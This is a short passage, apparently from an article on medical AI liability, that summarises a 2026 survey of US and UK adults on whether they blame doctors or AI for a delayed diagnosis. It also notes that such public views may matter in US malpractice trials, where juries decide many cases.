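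The public seems to expect doctors to answer for these errors. In *Explainable AI and public reactions to AI-involved adverse diagnostic events* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 652 adults in the United States and United Kingdom to judge a delayed diagnosis. According to UCSF CODEX, participants assigned less responsibility when AI acted alone than when doctors were involved, and they held clinicians responsible even when AI contributed to the decision. Explaining how the AI reached its conclusion did not substantially change their views. These views are not law, but they may matter in the United States, where juries decide many malpractice cases.
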